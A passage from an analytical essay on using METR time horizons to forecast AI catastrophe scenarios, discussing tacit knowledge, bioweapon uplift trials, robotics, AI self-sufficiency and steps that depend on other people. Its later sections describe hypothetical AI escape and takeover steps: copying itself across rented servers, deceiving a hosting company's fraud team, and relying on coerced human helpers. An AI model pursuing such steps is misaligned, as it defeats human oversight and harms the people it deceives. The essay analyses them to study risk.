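When nobody has completed a step, its human working time is a guess, because there are no successful attempts to average. Survival analysis, a method from medical research that METR's David Rein mentions in the interview with Filan, can also use failed attempts, but if everyone has failed, it gives only a minimum time.

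Many steps in these scenarios have no human precedent. Nobody has run a large AI system for months while its developer and several governments tried to shut it down, and nobody has automated a whole AI research laboratory. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* asks what it would mean for a person to have a 50 percent chance of completing a year-long task if that person might not manage it in ten years.

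Even one success may not settle how long a step takes. Imagine that 100 skilled people try a step for 100 hours each. One of them has the right idea and finishes just in time, while the other 99 would never have succeeded. A forecaster could describe this step in at least three ways:

| What the forecaster counts | Human working time | Wait with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The successful attempt | 100 hours | 5 months |
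| Everyone's effort | 10,000 hours | 29 months |
| The time a typical person would need | No finite number | No date |

METR's rule of averaging successful attempts would give 100 hours. That is sensible when most skilled people can finish the task and failures come from boredom or a badly matched assignment, but it is misleading when success depends on an idea that few people would ever have, because another 10,000 hours of an ordinary worker's time might achieve nothing.

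### Steps that turn on an idea

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more broadly to measuring difficulty in hours. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending information. Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail the Northwest Passage, the sea route through the Canadian Arctic. It makes little sense to call Amundsen's voyage three-fifths as hard. The two times are only 0.74 doublings apart, so a forecaster who treated these times as measures of difficulty would expect AI systems to manage a discovery like Shannon's less than three months after a voyage like Amundsen's.

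According to the essay, tasks can be hard in different ways that can't be measured in a common unit. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes enormous physical effort, while discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes scientific insight. The essay also points out that nobody would explain what made Isaac Newton unusual by the length of the tasks he could complete.

Several readers replied that METR's case rests on evidence rather than on a theory of difficulty. One compared the time horizon to scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with more data and computing power and have held up without a full explanation. Human time could likewise rank tasks well on average, even if it puts some pairs in the wrong order. The essay accepts that longer tasks tend to be harder, all else being equal, and that an odd measure can still predict something useful.

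The reply is convincing for the kind of work METR tests. Many engineers can do these tasks, their times can be averaged, and AI systems do fail more often at the longer ones. The reply is much weaker for a discovery like Shannon's, because only one person's time is known. If Shannon had found the theory in two years, the ranking would have put it below Amundsen's voyage. Nobody knows how long another engineer of the period would have needed, or whether most would ever have found it. Even a correct ranking wouldn't be enough to forecast a date, which also requires knowing how many doublings separate the tasks.

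How long people take to have an idea is therefore a poor guide to when AI systems will have it, but a long human time doesn't mean they can't. In a note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes steering the work toward a promising approach and then being amazed by what Claude added. Alpöge traces the argument to an older proof of a related result, so the approach was not wholly new, but Claude supplied some of its crucial ideas.

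### Why a clear test matters so much

The Riemann hypothesis is stated exactly, though no one has proved it, and Lean could check a proposed proof. Shannon had no such target when he developed information theory, and part of his achievement was working out what to measure and which questions to ask. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls problems with precise, automatically checkable answers "benchmarkable" and argues that they tend to be easier than others, though it allows that some famous mathematical problems are exceptions.

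*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that a clear test helps both in training and during the task itself. Developers can train models on work that software can score, and a model can keep testing and correcting its work as it goes, so an early mistake delays the project but doesn't ruin it. Redwood Research thinks the second advantage is larger.

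Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that AI time horizons were about 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100 times longer, on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. The forum version of Redwood's post defines a new idea as one that isn't already on the internet. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 would bring a forecast forward by about 16 months and a factor of 100 by two years. These estimates are for a 50 percent chance of success, and Redwood Research expected the horizon at 90 percent to be much shorter.

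Its own trials show that AI agents make much less progress when a task needs good ideas, even if the results are easy to check. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing which to pursue. Later models may do better, as the Riemann proof suggests, but success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research.

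Some long tasks remain hard for AI systems even when there is an exact test and no discovery is needed. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the MirrorCode benchmark with a score of 56 percent and that every model failed the most complex programs.

In a scenario where AI systems speed up AI research, tasks that take people the same number of hours can differ greatly in how easily AI systems can automate them. Rewriting an experiment's code to run faster is a good candidate for early automation, because agents can check its results against the original's at small scale. Improving a full training run is a worse candidate, even if it would take engineers no longer, because each serious test of a change uses a lot of computing power. Finding a better way to train models may also require an idea that nobody has had, in which case forecasters have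 no reliable estimate of human time to use.

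## When is the obstacle practical skill with physical things?

An AI model can skip the years people spend reading about a field, but practice is harder to skip. Someone who has done a delicate laboratory procedure many times may need four hours for it, while a beginner with the same written instructions may need months or never succeed. A forecaster who takes the experienced person's four hours as the human working time leaves out that practice, which a more careful written plan doesn't replace. The step will then look nearly solved, because on METR's curve a system with a 40-hour time horizon completes four-hour tasks 88 percent of the time.

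The experienced person has tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and can't fully put into written instructions. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. That "perhaps" matters a great deal to a forecaster, because if people have merely failed to write a detail down, somebody can still do so, and an AI system may work it out. If words can't convey the skill, somebody or something has to practice it.

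### Copying a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied physicists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Harry Collins told Physics Today that physicists who tried to build the laser from written articles alone all ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't produce a beam. One cause was a wire that was too long. The laser needs a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge, very close to one of its electrodes. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor there, but those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, too far away for the laser to work. Collins also writes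 in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded with the help of a go-between who had not built a laser.

A table of human working times would list this step as a few days, which was correct for the few people who had already built the device but far too low for everyone else. However, one sentence about the wire would have removed this particular obstacle, and a reader who knew enough electronics might have guessed the missing detail.

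Collins argues that even algebra depends on tacit rules. A pupil has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and no list of such rules could be complete. Language models nevertheless use algebraic symbols correctly, because they have learned from an enormous number of written examples. AI systems can therefore acquire tacit knowledge where there are examples to learn from, but text contains very few examples of how a tool feels in the hand.

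### The record of weapons programs

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to the bomb, using the historical record and designers' recollections. According to their summary in The Independent, Manhattan Project physicists at first expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

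Wigner understood the theory as well as anyone but still badly misjudged the work. A forecaster who asks a theorist how long a physical step would take risks getting a similarly wrong estimate.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than copying them. This is hard to test, since no country has lost all its designers and then started again. The size of Los Alamos isn't clear evidence that tacit knowledge matters either, because its staff were the first to attempt the job and nobody yet had much of the knowledge they needed, whether written or tacit.

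The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The book compares state programs with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and finds that such projects are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their backers expect, however much they spend. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so experience matters more than it does with inert materials. A badly managed program may also fail to pass on its members' skills.

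Richard Danzig and colleagues examined the cult more closely in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly by interviewing imprisoned members. The cult had money, several years and members with scientific training. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 12 people, but its biological program failed.

These histories are evidence that money and a degree are not enough. They are much weaker evidence of how large a barrier practical skill is, because a failed program may have lacked several things at once. Aum worked in secret and in a hurry, under an erratic leader, and any of these conditions could have caused people with adequate skill to fail. There are also very few known cases.

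### The argument that the barrier is overstated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper from the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied far too much on tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal training in chemistry but taught himself to make the explosive for a 2011 attack. They also cite written accounts of complex laboratory work as evidence that text can convey it.

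From such cases, Brent and McKelvey list "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words, including obtaining materials and carrying out technical procedures. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. In an earlier version of the paper, they warn that it may already be too late to introduce better tests.

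Revill and Jefferson take a middle position. They argue that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. For example, a video can show how somebody holds a tool, which a printed article can't.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn dangerous practical work alone. But Brent and McKelvey picked it because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the amateurs who tried something similar and gave up. His work also involved chemistry, and Aum's mixed record suggests that success with chemistry doesn't reliably predict success with living organisms. The conversations with the models are better evidence, but they show only that AI models can describe the work, and the dispute is mostly about what an unpracticed person can do with the description.

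### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

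The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring tiny volumes of liquid to keeping cells alive and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

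| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27 percent | 12 percent |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |

The AI models made no detectable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI help had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI help cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

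Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI help were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. These analyses were partly exploratory, but they are consistent with each other and suggest a modest benefit.

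The trial also gives a real example of a step with no sensible value for human working time. Each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, so METR's rule of averaging successful attempts would give at most 156 hours, a horizon AI would reach about seven months after a 40-hour one. Dividing all participants' time, some 22,600 hours, by the nine completions gives about 2,500 hours each, which AI would reach more than 21 months after the 40-hour horizon. Neither figure measures how long the 144 people who didn't finish would have needed, and some of them might never have finished.

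The experts also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected beginners to fail at growing cells, because people usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the participants managed it with the internet alone. Two tasks that the researchers had thought easier went much worse than planned. People who know a field well are apparently not good at identifying which of its steps depend on tacit knowledge.

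Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual skills better from demonstration than from text. If so, today's chatbots are poorly suited to helping with the manual part of the job, and a system that could watch people work and show them what to do might help more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after forecasters saw the result and one another's estimates. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

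### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

A low completion rate could mean that participants lacked manual skill or that the AI models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, separated these causes by examining the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one core task they looked at, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing anything by hand, and careful analysis on a computer was enough to make both choices.

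Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used in their last attempt. They found that 27 used the wrong materials and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plan could have worked, 12 (41 percent) completed the task. Nearly all the failures had seemed to happen during the hands-on work, because the original study recorded that 56 of the 60 requested the correct materials. But many participants had requested a whole range of materials and then used the wrong ones.

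Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable one. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate as the 29 people who had one, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a bad plan may also have been less skilled at lab work. It is also uncertain because the rate is based on only 29 people. Still, a lack of good advice explains a large part of the failure that seemed to come from a lack of manual skill.

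AI systems have become better at giving good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. But 17 people failed despite having a workable plan, so there is reason not to expect everyone to succeed, however good the model is.

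### What is known about later models

The trial covers the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case even for that period. Participants varied greatly in how they used the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though that is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, whereas someone starting from nothing would also have had to set up the laboratory and combine the tasks into one process.

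Later studies are mostly about work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems that required no laboratory work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), beginners with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, compared with a ratio of 1.42 in the laboratory study. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between these ratios doesn't measure tacit knowledge, but its direction is what one would expect if AI models help more with knowledge than with hands-on skill.

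Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI developer Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model in November 2026. Beginners used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners meaningful help. The result wasn't statistically significant, one unusual participant strongly influenced it, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

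Trials like these are too slow to keep up with AI progress. One of the researchers behind the 153-person trial wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers launched four new leading models while it was running. The researcher proposes a new trial about every six months. The researcher also calls for trials with experts, because trials with beginners provide little evidence about people who can recognize bad advice and may need only a little help to become dangerous.

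### Hiring people or renting a laboratory

An AI system can't carry out a physical step in a scenario by itself, so a person or machine has to do it. If a practiced worker does it, human working time is a reasonable measure again, because the step takes as long as the worker takes. The AI system doesn't need the skill, but it does need money and a way to persuade the worker, who may ask what the job is for.

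Unskilled people are easier to find than skilled ones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR imagines an AI system giving instructions through earpieces to people with cameras on their heads. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

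In the trial with beginners, unlike in this arrangement, participants decided when to ask for help, and the models saw only what people chose to show them. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day. A system that watched every movement could have caught mistakes as they happened, including ones a beginner wouldn't have thought to mention, though it still could not have steadied anyone's hands.

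Automated laboratories remove some of the manual work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to make a harmless test protein more cheaply. GPT-5 designed mixtures, software checked that the equipment could make them, robots ran the experiments, and the results went back to GPT-5. Over six months and six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422.

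At one minute of handling per mixture, a person would have needed 600 hours. In the automated laboratory, people prepared supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, before the experiments began, people also chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could work. They later improved two of the main ingredients in the same round that GPT-5 gained access to the internet and analysis tools. Costs fell most in that round, so nobody can say how much of the saving came from GPT-5.

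AI models can also write the robots' instructions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot, which then completed a routine procedure correctly in all three attempts. The drafts contained errors, such as wrong equipment names, but the model fixed them as soon as it received the error messages. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that practical skill can become a programming task when a robot can already perform the procedure. Human working time is a fair measure of difficulty for programming tasks.

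The range of such procedures is limited. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a laboratory can have all its machines connected and still be capable of only a few kinds of movement. The survey also describes a study in which agents operated a very sensitive microscope, and models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably work well in the laboratory.

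### Robots

Robots that could work in any laboratory or workshop would remove the need for human hands, but AI's measured performance on physical tasks is far behind its performance on software tasks. In the January 2026 post for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model released about two months later, was nearly five hours, roughly 145 times as long. If the coffee horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take 26 months to reach five hours. However, that doubling time comes from software, and a single figure for coffee isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

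Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical settings, found a smaller but still large gap in *Butter-Bench* (2025). Language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner to run errands around an office, such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40 percent, and people averaged 95 percent. The robot had no fingers, so the errands did not test manual dexterity. The models struggled most with planning movements through space and understanding what people wanted.

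The models in both measurements are now more than a year old. AI systems have since become far better at exploring unfamiliar settings on a screen, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The newest ones might well do better at delivering butter, but it is less clear that they would be much better at tasks that need a delicate grip.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether control or hardware is the bigger problem for robots. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and suspects that poor control is the main reason they aren't very useful. If so, better AI could make existing robots valuable quite suddenly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from adequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals, while a prototype robot may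 run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair within days.

Clara Collier, who led the discussion, added an argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that bears on tacit knowledge. Robots may not yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Models learned algebra from text, but without such sensors AI developers can't collect the examples a model would need to learn a manual skill. Other sensors might make up for the missing ones, as radar and laser scanners do for self-driving cars.

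If a robot learned such a skill, an operator could copy it to every robot of the same design. This is the strongest reason to think that a physical barrier could disappear everywhere within months of one robot overcoming it.

### How many people AI systems would still need

Some scenarios require AI systems to operate without people. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems and their machines could run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on, and keep growing, even if all humans died. An AI system that wanted to drive humanity extinct and survive would first need to be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

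Part of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. This is MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention, applied to chips. Cotra replies that developers will train AI systems on this work because it is so lucrative, and that more capable systems would learn the rest by trial and error.

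They also disagree about how many people AI systems would need. Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of the work in many jobs, with the rest left to a person on site, for instance at a mine in Chile. Adding up such jobs worldwide, Lee thinks AI systems would need far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra thinks a few thousand could be enough if millions of robots did the rest, but guesses that AI systems would currently need tens of millions too.

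Building the robots would take time in any case. If companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year, even if none broke. Fourteen years fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to that many robots, and is longer than Cotra's ten. Cotra's forecast also allows for superintelligent systems directing people and robots to develop tiny machines that copy themselves. That route would avoid most of this manufacturing, so nobody can estimate how long it would take from production figures.

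Cotra wants researchers to track how many people the AI industry depends on. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough to keep the industry running. For takeover scenarios, this count is more useful than any estimate of human working hours, because it measures how much human cooperation AI systems would still need.

### Which part of a physical step hours can measure

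A physical step usually includes a good deal of desk work, such as designing the procedure, choosing materials, writing instructions for machines and working out why an attempt failed. This work can go into a table of hours, and the notebooks from the trial show that it can decide the outcome.

Even so, a time horizon measured on software tasks overstates how well AI systems do some of the desk work. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice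 could lose points. In November, OpenAI released a test of a related skill, with 100 tasks on reading raw laboratory results. It did so because everyday results are often ambiguous or contradictory, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Tests like these are a better guide to how well AI systems do the desk work than a time horizon from programming.

An AI system's time horizon on desk work contains no information about its skill with physical things. Suppose a step takes a practiced team 60 hours at a desk and 40 at the bench, not counting time spent waiting for something to grow or arrive. A forecaster who assumes a 40-hour horizon and the usual doubling time would expect AI systems to have an even chance of completing the desk work about two months from now. The same calculation puts the 40 bench hours within reach today, but that result is meaningless.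 If the operator can hire practiced technicians or rent a machine that already does the procedure, the bench work may take only those 40 hours. If the operator has only beginners, the difficulty depends on how many of them would ever succeed, and in the one large trial about 6 in 100 did.

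## What changes when a step depends on other people or allows only one attempt?

An AI system that hires a technician for its bench work depends on someone who can ask questions, raise the price or refuse, and human working time doesn't measure that dependence. Suppose two steps in the escape scenario would each take a skilled person ten hours. In one, the AI system writes software to copy files between rented computers. In the other, it persuades a hosting company to keep its account open after a complaint. On METR's curve, a system with a 40-hour time horizon completes ten-hour tasks 77 percent of the time, so a forecaster would give both steps the same odds. But the system can fix the software and try again after each failure, whereas it may lose the account for good after one bad answer to the company's fraud team.

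### Steps in which other people react

The difficulty of bargaining with people, deceiving them or competing against them depends on how they respond, whereas a bug doesn't get harder to fix because someone is working on it. Ten hours may be enough to deceive a trusting supplier, but a hundred may achieve nothing with one who has heard the same story before. A forecaster who gives a single estimate of working time has assumed a particular opponent, usually without saying which.

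Other steps depend on who performs them. A finance director can approve a payment in a minute, but a stranger couldn't approve it even after a thousand hours of work. One minute is the correct working time for the director, but it leaves out the years spent earning the position. An AI system could try to deceive the director or pay someone else who has the authority, but that is a different step, in which the other person may resist. Trust also tends to grow over months of ordinary dealings, and human working time leaves out most of those months because it doesn't count waiting.

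Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a well-documented case of people talking an AI system into bad deals. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, tasks a person could do in a few minutes each. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

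In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering, and it was instructed to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop now had few losing weeks, and it opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

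Employees could still trick the agents. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the AI chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and, after more prompting, announced that a human employee had become the real chief executive.

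Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a first-person account from the newsroom, reports that Claudius kept strictly to its rules while only a few staff could message it. The newspaper then gave almost 70 journalists access, and one of them sent and received more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a free giveaway. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost more than $1,000.

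The work of running the shop was the same during the quiet days and the giveaway, but the customers were different. Nobody tested a human shopkeeper with the same 70 journalists, so the loss doesn't measure how far Claudius fell short of a person. The models are also at least about a year old. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and an AI system pursuing its own aims might be less eager to please. A system that is easy to cheat may still be good at persuading others, but an operation that has to support itself for months must be able to persuade people and avoid being cheated, because its suppliers, customers and accomplices can all try to cheat it.

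In a second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week, with an agent on each side of every bargain. Stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus, the stronger model, earned sellers an average of $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. The 186 deals came to just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the advantage was roughly 12 percent of the average price.

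Defenders complicate a forecast based on doubling times because they can use better AI systems too. A software step stays the same while AI systems improve, so the forecaster can count the doublings still needed. But if a hosting company's fraud team improves as fast as the AI system trying to fool it, the system may never get closer to success, and the calculated date is too early. If the defenders are slow to adopt new models, the step may suddenly become easier.

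### METR's messiness score

METR has tried to measure how much such complications matter. For the original horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each of the longer tasks had, and a task's messiness score was the number it had.

A few of the features concern other agents, such as a need to coordinate in real time or an opponent who exploits weak play. Several concern mistakes. A task gets a point if it uses up something the agent can't replace, another if the agent can't easily return to the starting state, and a third if a fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20 percent chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work. Most of the rest concern missing information, such as unclear scoring or no way to check an answer.

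METR's tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length alone would predict, so moving from the average score to 8 would lower it by about 39 percentage points. On METR's curve, the success rate of a system with a 40-hour horizon falls by about as much when a task grows from 4 hours to 40. At the recent doubling time, a tenfold increase in horizon takes about a year.

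However, between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the less messy half. This suggests that messiness delays AI systems but does not stop them, at least up to a messiness score of 8. Steps in catastrophe scenarios may well score higher, and the data do not cover tasks that messy.

The 8-point penalty may also be too large. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, so the messiness score may predict less about later models. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length. Changes that make a task messier for people can even help an AI system. One task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. When the researchers scrambled the file names and removed a hint, people's time rose from 24 minutes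 to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original hint had led o1 to search for an exact phrase that wasn't there and then guess.

The score has a more basic limitation for steps that depend on other people. It adds one point for an opponent, the same as for a missing answer key, though an opponent can decide the outcome alone. None of the tasks required cooperating or competing with a person, so METR had no data to estimate how large that effect is. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it.

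### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In most software tests, an agent can run its program, see it fail and fix it, but it can't do this with a payment or a message to a stranger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Those two actions caused the failure, and restarting the agent would not have reversed either.

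Wang and colleagues then traced the source of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical failure, the error occurred about 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents received evidence against the error before the end, and in most of those runs none of them acted on it. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 similarly kept following old rules after a message had changed them. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A restored agent may also repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

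Claude did the tracing. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from errors. But it suggests that retrying helps less than one might expect, even where the rules allow it.

### The distance from 50 percent to 99 percent

A 50 percent success rate is too low for a series of steps that each allow only one attempt. To have an 80 percent chance of completing 20 such steps, a system needs to succeed at each about 99 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ is 0.82). The forecaster should therefore compare each step with the 99 percent horizon. This is shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but how much shorter depends on which curve the forecaster fits to the same results.

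On METR's logistic curve, with the average slope of 0.6 that METR found, a task with a 99 percent chance of success has to be about 1/200 as long as one with a 50 percent chance. The log-odds of 99 percent are 4.6, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 7.7 halvings in task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, in which the system has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life. This would explain why a system that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. The ratio of the two horizons is

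99 percent horizon / 50 percent horizon = ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145

or about one-seventieth.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of a fatal error change as the task goes on. A shape parameter of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a shape below 1 means the system becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The Weibull ratio is Ord's ratio raised to the power of one divided by the shape.

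| Curve | 50 percent horizon divided by 99 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon if the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours | Wait until the 99 percent horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | about 200 | 12 minutes | 28 months |
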